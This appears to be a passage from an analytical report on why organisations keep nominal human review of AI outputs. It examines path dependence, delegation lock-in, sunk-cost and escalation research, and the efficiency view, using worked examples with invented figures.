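Learning effects arise because people get faster and more reliable at whatever they repeat. With a new method they have to start learning again, so it looks worse than the old one at first, even if it would eventually be better. Organisations also tend to reward staff more for improving familiar routines than for looking for new ones. With practice, human reviewers may get better at finding errors, or they may only get better at clearing the queue.

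Suppose a reviewer costs £30 an hour and 2% of outputs are wrong. At first the reviewer spends five minutes on each output and catches 60% of the errors. After a year the reviewer spends 30 seconds on each and catches 6%.

| In 100 hours of review | At first | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Cost per output | £2.50 | £0.25 |
| Wrong outputs | 24 | 240 |
| Errors caught | 14.4 | 14.4 |
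| Errors that pass | 9.6 | 225.6 |

A manager who tracks the cost per output sees it fall tenfold to 25 pence, and any new method has to compete with that figure. Yet the reviewer catches no more errors per hour than before, and lets through more than twenty times as many. Learning of this kind makes the procedure more attractive to the organisation and less useful as a safeguard. It also has a limit, because review time cannot fall below zero, and Sydow and colleagues note that the cost curve flattens after a while.

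Adaptive expectation effects arise when people choose a practice because they expect others to choose it. They may want to be on the winning side, or fear that colleagues will treat them as outsiders. The head of one department may keep the approval step because head office and the other departments seem certain to expect it. The other heads see this and draw the same conclusion. This can happen even if all of them privately doubt that the step catches anything.

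Expectations can also produce the behaviour that confirms them. Sydow and colleagues give the example of managers who assume their employees are lazy and impose strict controls, and employees who respond by doing as little as possible. Similarly, a manager who assumes that reviewers just click through files without examining them may give them more files and less information, which leaves them unable to do a proper review.

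This mechanism overlaps with the legitimacy view, since fear of looking irresponsible is one of its causes. The two views differ on whether the pressure grows with adoption. A law that has always required human approval, regardless of how many organisations comply, is a reason to keep the procedure but not a source of increasing returns.

Sydow and colleagues regard path dependence as the exception among organisational practices. Their theory gives no reason to presume that a particular review procedure is locked in. The four mechanisms are plausible, but that doesn't show that any of them is strong enough to outweigh the advantages of a better method.

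### Why public bodies may take longer to change

Public agencies carry out much of the human review described earlier, including in benefits decisions and police risk assessments. Pierson argues that increasing returns are especially common, and especially hard to reverse, in politics and public institutions.

Public institutions rely on rules that bind everyone, including people who dislike them, and citizens and organisations adapt to those rules by acquiring particular skills and relationships. Pierson considers it misleading to call these investments sunk costs, as people often do, because they go on producing benefits that a change of course would destroy. The months a caseworker spent in training cannot be recovered, but the office still benefits from the speed the caseworker gained and would lose that benefit by switching.

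Markets correct bad practices mainly through competition and learning. Competition is weak in the public sector. Customers can leave a company whose service is poor, and a rival with a better method can replace it, but a person whose disability claim goes wrong can't take it to another benefits agency. Pierson replies that Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about far-sighted owners has little relevance here, since nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital to build it.

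Learning is difficult for public bodies because they pursue several aims at once and have no single measure of success like profit. Even when results are clearly bad, it may be hard to tell which part of a complicated system caused them. People also tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and filter out the rest. An agency that believes in its reviewers could easily read a long run of approvals as proof that the software is good and the reviewers are careful.

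Elected politicians have little reason to take on problems of this kind, because the drawbacks of switching usually come early and the benefits late. Pierson recounts that in 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on a pension shortfall that would be somebody else's problem in 2010. Similarly, a minister who expects to move on in two years would have to manage the disruption of starting a new review process that takes three years to build, and the improvement would come under a successor.

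Finally, the people who design public institutions often deliberately make them hard to change. They expect opponents to take power one day, so they write rules that their opponents can't easily undo, even if that means they can't either. A legislature that fears a future government will automate benefits decisions might write human approval into statute. This would make the approval step hard for a hostile minister to remove, but also hard to remove if evidence showed it had stopped working.

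Pierson adds that authority can also produce positive feedback, because people who have it can change the rules to give themselves more. Sydow and colleagues do not count this as a self-reinforcing mechanism in their sense, because it begins with an unequal relationship, whereas a path begins with an open choice. In human review, for instance, a compliance department might grow because it runs the approvals and then use its influence to demand more of them. Pierson's account would treat this as a form of increasing returns, while Sydow and colleagues would treat it as an ordinary exercise of power.

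The argument has limits even within politics. Governments can sometimes force everyone to change at once, as Britain did when it adopted metric measurements, although Pierson thinks this works mainly when switching costs are low and the problem is coordination. The contrast with business is also a matter of degree. Insurers face competition, but patients can hardly compare how carefully each insurer reviews its denials, so competition may put little pressure on insurers to improve those reviews.

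### When not checking becomes the habit

Organisational path dependence explains how a procedure can persist, but not why the people carrying it out stop checking. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses Arthur's ideas to address the closely related question of when people will verify AI output and when they will simply accept it.

Hila describes several strategies, from arguing with an output to accepting it by default. People move between them according to how far they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Users who trust the system and care mainly about volume are likely to settle into accepting almost everything, a state Hila calls "throughput lock-in". Because they check so little, they are slow to discover the errors that might change their minds.

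The habit of accepting AI outputs unchecked can spread to more careful people. If most users do this and get through more work, anyone who still verifies falls behind. Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in" and models it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by not checking, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone checked.

To describe this, Hila revises Arthur's payoff. In simplified notation, a person who delegates to AI receives

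U = P(n)/C + r·n

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort the process takes, and r is what each user gains from every other user doing the same. Arthur treated a technology's own merits as fixed, but in Hila's version quality depends on how many people delegate. Quality may rise at first, but beyond some threshold it falls because undetected errors accumulate and people lose the ability to judge the output.

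The payoff U can keep rising while quality P falls. When one more person delegates, U changes by r + ΔP/C, where C is effort, so it rises as long as r is larger than the loss of quality per unit of effort. Hila gives no numbers, but an invented example with fifty people illustrates this. Delegation takes an effort of 1, and its quality is 10 until twenty people delegate, after which each further person lowers it by 0.2. Each person who delegates adds 0.3 to everyone's payoff.

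| People who delegate | Quality, P | P/C | r·n | Payoff, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 15 | 19 |

Suppose that careful checking always gives a quality of 10 but takes twice the effort, so that P/C is 5, and that it also gains 0.3 from each person who does it. The first person to choose gets 10.3 from delegating and 5.3 from checking, so they reasonably delegate. Once all fifty people delegate, quality has fallen by more than half, and checking gives better results for the effort. But one person who went back to checking would get only 5.3, instead of the 19 they get from delegating, even though each person would get 20 if all fifty checked.

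If each extra person lowered quality by more than 0.3, delegation would become less rewarding as it spread, and the lock-in might eventually break down. Hila likewise expects delegation lock-in to become unstable if undetected errors multiply. He also considers other outcomes possible, including one where a stubborn minority of careful users keeps everyone else from delegating completely.

Combining this model with the theory of organisational paths gives the more specific hypothesis that nominal review involves two lock-ins at once. The organisation is locked into the form of the review, which requires a person to approve every output, and its reviewers have settled into approving without checking. Both can persist because the corridor lets a reviewer stop checking without departing from the procedure.

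Each lock-in could also strengthen the other. Fast approvals make the procedure cheap, which gives the organisation less reason to replace it. The organisation then sets its staffing and deadlines by the fast pace. In the earlier example, a reviewer who went back to spending five minutes on each output would finish a tenth of the usual quota, and the office would need ten times as many reviewers if everyone spent that long. A single conscientious reviewer can't restore real checking under those conditions, for much the same reason that a single department couldn't gain by leaving the legacy review.

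Hila wants institutions to pull people out of delegation lock-in with audits, penalties and compulsory workflow steps, which he expects to work because they change what individuals gain from checking. A rule that requires a person to approve every output is one such step. If the hypothesis is right, though, a rule that rewards only the approval may entrench the form of the review without changing the reviewer's incentives.

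Hila's paper presents a theoretical model of individual AI users and populations of them. It has no data and doesn't model an employer's review procedure, so it doesn't test any of this. The idea of two simultaneous lock-ins is an inference from his work and that of Sydow and colleagues, who allow for several paths in one organisation but expect a tightly integrated unit to have one at most. They think coexisting paths are more likely where parts of an organisation have some autonomy. Reviewers who decide for themselves how closely to read a file may or may not have enough autonomy for this.

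A simpler explanation for reviewers who don't check is lack of time. At the pace ProPublica described, Cigna's doctors could not have examined a claim properly even on their first morning, before they had formed any habit or seen how fast their colleagues worked. Reviewers' behaviour would count as a separate lock-in only if skipping checks became more attractive the longer they did it, or the more of their colleagues did it.

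## The sunk-cost view: when past investment keeps an empty review going

An organisation might keep an ineffective review for a simpler reason than lock-in: its managers have spent a lot on it and don't want to admit that the money is gone. They may have bought the software, trained the reviewers and told the board that a person would check every output. The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue something because one has already put money, time or effort into it. Escalation of commitment is a closely related pattern in which people continue a failing project, or put more into it, to justify having started it.

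The evidence for both comes mostly from students making decisions about imaginary companies, so applying it to human review of AI is an inference. The experiments have also produced mixed results.

### Does responsibility make people reinvest?

*Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the founding experiment, in which business students played an executive at a struggling appliance manufacturer. They looked at ten years of sales and profits for two divisions, then gave $10 million of research money to one of them. The scenario then moved forward five years, and half the students learned that the division they had funded had done badly while the other had recovered. The other half learned the opposite. All of them then divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked. Other students skipped the first choice and read that somebody else had made it.

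Among students who had made the first choice themselves, those with bad results gave 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) to the division they had originally backed, while those with good results gave it 46.0%. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited the choice. The usual interpretation is that people who feel responsible for a bad decision try to prove it right.

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), who report these figures in *Escalation Bias*, point out that the students had too little information to work out which division offered the better return, so investing in either was defensible. The experiment can therefore show that responsibility and bad news changed what the students did, but not that the responsible students decided wrongly.

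Armstrong and his co-authors obtained the original materials and replaced the research budget with spending on advertising or product design. All 365 participants made the first choice themselves. They put an average of 54.1% of the new money into their original choice after bad results and 55.2% after good ones, across seven comparisons. Reinvestment was higher after bad results in only two of the seven, and neither of those differences was statistically significant.

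A later attempt stayed closer to the original. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's text in translation to Polish speakers, 365 after exclusions. Participants put more money into whichever product looked more promising and showed no sign of escalation. The researchers left out one step, in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice in writing. If self-justification causes the effect, that omission might have weakened it. But Armstrong's participants did explain their choice in writing and didn't escalate either.

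Other results are more favourable. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it involved a financial loss and they had made the first investment. In *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a test with 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad outcomes both contributed to escalation, but it could occur without them. Białek and colleagues also mention an experiment in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not. For a longer list of possible causes, they point to a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues.

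Personal responsibility for a bad decision can probably make people more reluctant to abandon it, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will. This is a weak basis for assuming that personal responsibility explains any particular organisation's behaviour.

Evidence from working organisations is scarcer. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* examined whether escalation falls when the person who made the first decision doesn't make the later ones, and found conditional support for this in a functioning organisation. However, Armstrong and colleagues describe another study by the same three researchers, in which employees of a single organisation made decisions about selling expenses and showed no escalation. The researchers suspected that the employees were used to such decisions. Managers who have run a review queue for years may also resist escalation,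 though they rarely have to decide whether the queue should exist.

### Does the amount already paid matter?

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the effect of past spending more directly. They randomly charged the first 60 season-ticket buyers at the Ohio University Theater the normal price of $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. They excluded six people buying as couples, then collected the colour-coded stubs after each play.

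| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who had paid full price for their theatre tickets used more of them in the first half of the season than people who had paid less, but the groups did not differ significantly in the second half. Everyone held the same tickets, so the price should not have affected whether an evening at the theatre was worth the trouble.

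This evidence comes from a real purchase, which makes it more persuasive than a questionnaire, but the result is fragile. The groups were small, and the first-half differences passed the usual 5% threshold only under a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The fading of the effect also matters for human review, because a review platform may stay in use for a decade. If the influence of its price wears off within a year, something else must explain why the platform is kept after that.

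The best-known of their questionnaires concerned an airline company developing a plane that radar could not detect. In one version, the company had put $10 million into the project and was 90% finished when a competitor launched a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the remaining money to finish the project. In the other version, the company had spent nothing and could use its last $1 million to start the project. Only 10 of 60 students said they would do so.

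The gap is very large, but the two versions differ in how much work remains as well as in how much money has been spent. Having little work left may be a separate reason to finish the plane, and that reason wouldn't apply to a review platform that has been running for years.

A related result may apply better. Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among students whose company had already invested and 34% among those whose company had not. Managers who have paid for a review might similarly overestimate how well it works, which would give them less reason to test it.

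Their printing-press experiment bears more directly on why an organisation refuses a better method. Students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offered them a computerised press for $10,000 that was 50% faster than their current one and cost about half as much to run. When the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students chose to buy the competitor's press, but only 43 of 81 did when it had gone on a new press of their own. One student who refused explained, "I already have a good, new press that costs a lot of money."

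Arkes and Blumer conclude that people dislike appearing wasteful, and buying a second press makes the first look like a waste. By analogy, a manager who has a new approval platform may turn down a cheap and better way of checking because it would leave the platform idle. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated later experiments by Arkes and reproduced two of three results. In one scenario, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice.

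Not all of the 1985 evidence points to sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and could go on only one. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, which Arkes and Blumer treat as one of their purest demonstrations of the sunk-cost effect. But when they told other students that both trips were prizes, worth $100 and $50, 44 of 86 still chose Michigan, although they had paid nothing. This version was meant to test whether personal involvement strengthens the effect, but Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion, partly because personal commitment is hard to manipulate in a questionnaire. The result could also mean that people take a higher price as evidence of a better trip, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about sunk costs.

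### When it makes sense to count a sunk cost

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that responding to sunk costs is often rational when the whole situation is considered, although economics courses usually teach that a rational person ignores them. They give three kinds of reason: what past spending reveals, how it affects a reputation, and how it limits the money and time that remain.

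All three could apply to human review. An agency that has spent years fixing its review software knows its faults, whereas a replacement might have faults nobody has found. If the agency promised that a person would approve every decision, withdrawing the promise might make people doubt its other promises. If the software used up the technology budget for the next five years, the agency can't afford a better replacement. In each case, the past investment matters only because it has changed what the agency knows, what others expect of it or what it can afford.

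Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, offer a less obvious explanation based on forgetting. A person who starts an expensive project presumably had good reasons to think it valuable. If they later forget those reasons but remember the price, they can take the price as a sign that the project looked promising. In the paper's experiment, participants showed the sunk-cost pattern when the design limited their memory, and the opposite tendency when it did not.

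Organisations forget in much the same way when staff leave. A new head of operations may know that the review platform cost £2 million but not what the people who bought it expected it to catch. The new head could reasonably assume that they had a good reason for buying it. That assumption becomes much weaker once somebody measures the catch rate, which is direct evidence of what the review does.

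These arguments probably can't account for every sunk-cost effect. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants earn a lottery by doing a task, then let them exchange it for one that was unambiguously better. 23% kept the worse lottery. About a third of the effect came from the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. Hidden information or a tight budget is unlikely to explain refusing a better lottery offered on the spot, so some participants were probably just making a mistake. However, 77% switched, and an organisation has more people who might notice the mistake.

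### Escalation compared with lock-in

Escalation and lock-in look alike from the outside, since in both cases people continue a practice despite poor results. Sydow and colleagues distinguish the two because lock-in requires an earlier period of success, which escalation lacks. They add that escalation involves no increasing returns and that people persist in it partly because they fear losing face.

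They also deny that a large past investment is enough to make an organisation path dependent, since every organisation has past investments. Moreover, in standard economic theory, a firm with a better project can always raise new money for it. Sydow and colleagues call this argument idealised because it assumes an efficient capital market. It seems even less realistic for a benefits agency, which depends on a fixed budget.

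Suppose two benefits offices both have reviewers who catch one error in twenty. In the first office, reviewers caught most errors for three years, until their caseload tripled. In the second, the screen never showed the claimant's file, so reviewers caught very little from the first day. The first office could be locked in, while the second could be a case of escalation but can't be path dependent in Sydow and colleagues' sense. An outsider would need the early catch rates to tell the two apart, and few organisations have probably recorded them.

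The distinction is harder to draw once the first office's review has stopped working, because the manager who introduced it may start defending it for the same reasons as the second office's manager. A successful beginning rules out escalation as Sydow and colleagues define it, but the manager may still try to save face later. Both explanations could then be true of the same office at the same time.

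Escalation also doesn't explain well why organisations with nominal review keep the procedure but spend very little on the checking. In Staw's experiment, people put more money into the option that had disappointed them. A manager determined to prove that human review works would presumably hire more reviewers or give them more time. A different account of sunk investment explains the low spending better, without assuming any bias.

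### A review platform that is already paid for

Suppose an organisation has spent £2 million, none of it recoverable, on a platform that sends every AI recommendation to a reviewer and records the reviewer's signature. The platform handles 100,000 cases a year, and a reviewer costs £60 an hour. Having a signature on every case is worth £300,000 a year to the organisation, for instance because it helps in legal disputes. The AI's errors would cost the organisation £1 million a year if nobody caught any of them.

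In this example with invented numbers, management can have reviewers spend either 20 seconds or 10 minutes on each case. The short check prevents 5% of the losses from errors, and the long one prevents 60%.

| Each year, compared with no review | 20-second check | 10-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours | 556 | 16,667 |
| Cost of reviewers | £33,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Value of the signatures | £300,000 | £300,000 |
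| Losses prevented | £50,000 | £600,000 |
| Net benefit | £317,000 | −£100,000 |

The short check is clearly better for the organisation, although it is only nominal review. The long check is a real safeguard, but the organisation would do better with no review than with it.

The table excludes the £2 million because that money is gone whatever management decides. But the earlier spending explains why the short check is so cheap. An organisation without a platform would have to spend £2 million to gain £317,000 a year, and would need more than six years to recover the money, even ignoring interest. If the platform were likely to last only five years, the organisation shouldn't buy it. Two organisations with identical cases and equally rational managers would therefore behave differently if only one already owned the platform.

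The purchase may have been sensible at the time. Suppose the AI system was much worse when the platform was new, and uncaught errors would have cost £3 million a year. The long check would have prevented £1.8 million of those losses, leaving a gain of £1.1 million a year after paying the reviewers, so the platform would have recovered its price in under two years. Then the AI improved, and potential losses fell to £1 million a year. Careful checking no longer paid for itself, but the organisation still had the platform, and the signatures were still valuable. The organisation moved from real to nominal review, although nobody had made a mistake or was trying to justify a past one.

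The value of a signature doesn't affect the choice between the two checks, because both produce one. Moving from 20 seconds to 10 minutes costs an extra £967,000 and prevents only an extra £550,000 of losses. The long check would be the better choice only if uncaught errors cost the organisation more than about £1.76 million a year. The value of the signatures does affect whether to keep the review at all, because without that value the short check would be worth only £17,000 a year.

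This lets us separate the rational decision from the sunk-cost mistake. Suppose the platform also costs £100,000 a year to run. With the signatures, the short check still brings in £217,000 a year, and management should keep it. If a change in the law made the signatures worthless, the review would lose £83,000 a year, and management should close it. A manager who kept it open because of the £2 million would be making the mistake that Arkes and Blumer describe. An observer may find it hard to tell the two situations apart, because managers might say "we've already spent two million" in both, even though the remark is irrelevant in the first and a bad reason to continue in the second.

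The best check for the organisation may still be worse overall. The £1 million covers only the organisation's own losses. If errors also cost claimants £1 million a year, the long check would be worth £500,000 to everyone combined and the short one £367,000. The organisation would still choose the short check, because it doesn't pay for the claimants' losses.

### When sunk investment keeps a review nominal

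The experiments and the calculation suggest that past investment is most likely to keep a review nominal when the organisation has already paid for the apparatus, the main thing the review still needs is reviewers' attention, and the organisation gets credit for having a review whether or not it works. This outcome is also more likely when failures are hard to see and the people who approved the system still have to answer for it.

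The first three are enough for managers who calculate correctly. Arithmetic partly supports the role of a paid-for apparatus, since anything already bought is cheaper to keep using than to buy again. So does the printing-press experiment, in which owning a new press made people less willing to accept a better one. No experiment has tested either effect on a review platform.

We can infer from how such systems work that attention is the main remaining cost. Software can route a case and store a signature for almost nothing, but a careful reading takes the same ten minutes every time. An organisation that needs to save money can therefore save the most by cutting reviewers' time. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim is consistent with this, but the company may have worked at that pace for other reasons.

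The result depends on an assumption about how much credit the form earns by itself, and that amount will vary widely between organisations. If auditors or courts gave credit only for reviews that catch errors, the 20-second check would lose nearly all its value.

When failures stay hidden, credit for the review and managers' belief in it both survive. Participants in the escalation experiments learned plainly that their choice had gone badly, and Armstrong and colleagues cite studies in which people escalated at first but stopped after repeated bad news. An organisation that never measures its catch rate may not receive that news, and its managers would then have little reason to stop. They would, however, be continuing a project they wrongly thought successful, which isn't quite the situation Staw studied. The evidence supports the claim that repeated bad news weakens escalation, but it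 is an inference that nominal review persists because such news seldom arrives.

Continuing responsibility has the most direct experimental support and also the most conflicting results. Besides Staw's experiment and the attempts to repeat it, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that people were more likely to persist when they believed a partner could see their decisions. The researchers had not predicted this result, so it needs confirmation. It suggests that being watched matters as well as having made the original choice. An executive who told a board or a parliamentary committee that a person would check every decision is in a similar position.

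The effect of a staff change depends on why the review survives. If it survives mainly because its sponsor is defending an old decision, a successor with no stake in that decision should be more willing to drop or repair the review, as Dunegan and colleagues' findings tentatively suggest. If it survives because the platform is already paid for and the signatures are valuable, the successor will keep it for the same reasons.

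## The efficiency view: that keeping the old review can be the sensible choice

A manager who keeps a weak review because the organisation already owns the platform and the signatures are useful may be making the right decision. The efficiency view extends this reasoning to most practices that look outdated. If an organisation keeps a method that seems worse than an alternative, the most likely explanation is that switching would cost more than it is worth. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis developed this argument in the 1990s in reply to Arthur and David. Their argument concerned products in markets, so applying it to human review is an analogy.

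### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but they deny that this alone shows that anything has gone wrong.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists and would take some effort or money to reverse, but no better choice was available. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. A firm that keeps a paid-for machine until it wears out is another example.

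In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret the choice, and switching may be expensive. Liebowitz and Margolis don't regard the outcome as inefficient in any meaningful sense, because nobody could have done better with what they knew.

Third-degree path dependence occurs when people don't take a better, feasible option even though somebody knows of it or once did. Liebowitz and Margolis call this inefficiency "remediable", a term they borrow from the economist Oliver Williamson.

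Let V(a) be everything that an action a brings in over time, minus everything it costs. If people chose a₀ when they could have chosen a₁, the three degrees are:

| | Is V(a₁) greater than V(a₀)? | Did anyone know this in time to act? |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | No | Does not arise |
| Second degree | Yes | No |
| Third degree | Yes | Yes |

The costs include the effort of getting everyone to move together. In the earlier example of twenty departments, a joint move would raise their total benefit from 240 to 380. If those are yearly figures and the move costs 200, the gains will exceed the cost in under two years. If management knew this and did nothing, that would be a third-degree case. But if a new AI system will make both methods obsolete in a year, the move would cost 200 and gain only 140, so the departments should keep their current method.

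Liebowitz and Margolis think that only the third degree shows a real failure, and that it is rare. It requires a known better option that nobody takes, yet the people who would benefit should be willing to pay for the change. Liebowitz and Margolis cite the video recorder as evidence that markets can overcome an early lead. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines, which recorded for longer, arrived in 1977 and were outselling Betamax by more than two to one by mid-1979.

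They also questioned Arthur's example of a hundred adopters who all choose the worse technology. If adopters knew all the payoffs, and each person's payoff depended on how many people eventually joined, they would choose the better technology from the start. If payoffs depended only on earlier adopters, as Arthur intended, anyone who understood them would wait for somebody else to go first. Puffert defends Arthur by citing the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that the model applies when people have limited information. That seems right, but limited information makes the result a second-degree case.

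### The QWERTY dispute

QWERTY became the test case because David had made a strong claim about it. In his account, the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming. Remington began making the machine in the 1870s, but at the start of the 1880s the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival machines soon avoided jamming, and some had a more sensible keyboard.

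Teachers developed touch typing in the late 1880s for Remington's QWERTY keyboard, and this decided the contest between keyboards. Offices then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Retraining typists was expensive and rearranging keys was cheap, so between 1895 and 1905 the main rival manufacturers began to offer QWERTY too.

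David then argued that the market had settled on "the wrong system". August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a different keyboard layout in 1932. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists' extra speed on it reportedly repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis treat this as a third-degree claim. If it were true, every employer of typists would have been passing up an easy profit.

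*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy's evidence for the Dvorak keyboard was weak. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that Dvorak was a Navy commander whose job was to find ways to speed up the Navy's production. It gives the reported gain as about 74%. In a text reposted on Yarchive, Margolis objects that the Navy compared groups that were not alike and measured them differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' speed on their first and last days, but for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four days with the average of the last four. Averaging would raise a learner's starting figure and lower the final one, making the QWERTY group's progress look smaller.

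A government test in 1956 was less favourable to Dvorak. According to the online article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Earle Strong retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak, and they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then gave them further training alongside typists of equal ability who practised on QWERTY, and found no benefit from switching.

Strong's design matters because it compares the new method with an improved version of the old one. If a new layout makes someone who types for 1,000 hours a year 5% faster, they save about 48 hours a year and recover 100 hours of retraining in just over two years. But if 100 hours of extra QWERTY practice would produce the same gain, there is no reason to switch. Similarly, anyone proposing to replace a human review should ask what the same money would achieve if spent on giving the existing reviewers more time.

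Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) defends David. Liebowitz and Margolis cited ergonomic studies that found Dvorak faster by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and considered this no clear advantage. Kay replies that competition normally rewards small advantages, so something must have blocked this one. He also calculates that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have found in 1873. If so, it was a sensible choice that outlived its purpose, much like the changed-conditions version of Arthur's model.

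Puffert reports a higher estimate of Dvorak's advantage, about 10%, from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. He adds that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation of how touch typing spread QWERTY. They argued that manufacturers could have taught typists to use other keyboards, but gave no evidence that any did. He still accepts their conclusion that switching now would cost more than it would gain. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) also cites a 2009 laboratory study that found no lasting lock-in to an inferior product. The evidence therefore fits a second-degree case better than a third-degree one, since typists probably inherited a slightly worse keyboard that isn't worth replacing.

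### Are the three degrees a fair test?

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, objects that the third degree is almost empty by definition. It covers people who know they would all gain from a change, even after all the costs of making it, and rational people would hardly stay in that position for long. He thinks the more useful question is whether they would have been better off had they started on a different path.

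David adds that some switching costs could have been avoided. Suppose an office ordered software that cannot release a letter without an approval. Changing it now would cost £500,000, which may be a good reason to leave it alone. But if a flexible version would have cost only £20,000 more at the start, the office lost something by not buying it. Liebowitz and Margolis would count this as a failure only if somebody could have known at the time that the flexibility would be worth the money.

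Whether a remedy is feasible also depends on who is allowed to act. David points out that Williamson distinguished remedies that private parties can arrange from those that need public authority. Puffert gives the example of the small, outdated wagons that carried British coal until the mid-twentieth century. Replacing them and related equipment would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. However, collieries and others owned many of the wagons, and regulations obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate the owners. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the coal and railway industries. Puffert thinks this may be a third-degree case, although nobody has shown that the benefits would have justified the cost of changing the rules earlier.

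### Applying the test to human review

The three degrees might look like this in a benefits office:

- **First degree:** The office has reviewers take cases in order of arrival. Sorting them by the size of the claim would have worked equally well. The software now assumes the first system, and the office loses nothing by keeping it.
- **Second degree:** The office builds its software around individual approvals when reviewers are catching most errors. The caseload then triples unexpectedly, and a sampled audit would have been a better investment. Replacing the software now would cost more than it would save.
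- **Third degree:** A test shows that reviewers catch 5% of errors. A trial shows that a sampled audit would prevent far more harm for the same money and repay the cost of switching within a year. The director has the authority to switch and keeps the review anyway.

A critic who calls a review inefficient therefore has to name an alternative that was available, better even after counting switching costs, and known to be better. A low catch rate isn't enough, because the alternative might catch even less, or the transition might cost more than the missed errors do.

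Whether an alternative is better also depends on whose gains and losses count. Liebowitz and Margolis add up everyone's, whether or not the winners compensate the losers. In the earlier platform example, the 20-second check was best for the organisation, but the 10-minute check was worth £133,000 a year more once claimants' losses were counted too. If a regulator knew this and could bring about the longer check for less than that amount, keeping the 20-second check would meet the third-degree test.

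The argument that remediable failures are rare is also less convincing inside an organisation, because a better way of reviewing claims usually has no owner who would profit if it spread.

### What a weak check might still do

A catch rate as low as 5% can understate what a review contributes. The reasons are plausible inferences, so an organisation relying on any of them should try to test it.

A review may deter carelessness. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, partly because staff enter claimants' details incorrectly, and reviewers catch 10 of the errors. If removing the review made those staff less careful and raised the number of wrong outputs to 260, the review would be preventing 70 errors rather than 10. But deterrence works only while staff believe that someone checks the outputs. A review could also make staff less careful, if they expect a reviewer to correct their mistakes.

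The few errors that reviewers catch may be the expensive ones. Suppose 198 of the 200 errors cost £100 each and the other two cost £100,000 each. Reviewers who catch nine small errors and one large one catch only 5% of the errors, but they prevent £100,900 of the £219,800 in losses, or about 46%. This could happen where large errors are easy to spot, such as a payment with three extra zeros. It is less likely where the most harmful errors look ordinary, as a wrongful refusal of treatment might.

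Abolishing a review can also be hard to reverse. The experienced reviewers leave, and the organisation would have to hire and train new ones if the AI system got worse. But people who only click through a queue are already losing the skill that the organisation wants to keep. A small team that regularly decides cases without seeing the AI's recommendation might preserve more of that skill at lower cost.

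### The value of waiting

An organisation may be right to keep a review it knows is worse if it expects to learn something important soon. Waiting lets it decide with better information, and the value of being able to do so is called option value. This could matter a great deal when AI systems and the rules governing them change every few months.

Suppose an agency can replace its nominal review with a sampled audit for £300,000, which it could not recover. The audit would be worth £100,000 more than the review this year and £600,000 more in total over later years. But there is an even chance that a new law or a new AI system will make the audit useless at the end of this year.

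| | Audit stays useful | Audit becomes useless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now | £400,000 | −£200,000 | £100,000 |
| Wait a year, then decide | £300,000 | £0 | £150,000 |

Switching now is better than never switching, but waiting is better still. The agency gives up £100,000 in the first year and avoids an even chance of wasting £300,000, which is worth £150,000 on average. If g is the gain from switching a year earlier, C is the unrecoverable cost and q is the chance that the switch proves useless, waiting is better when

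qC > g

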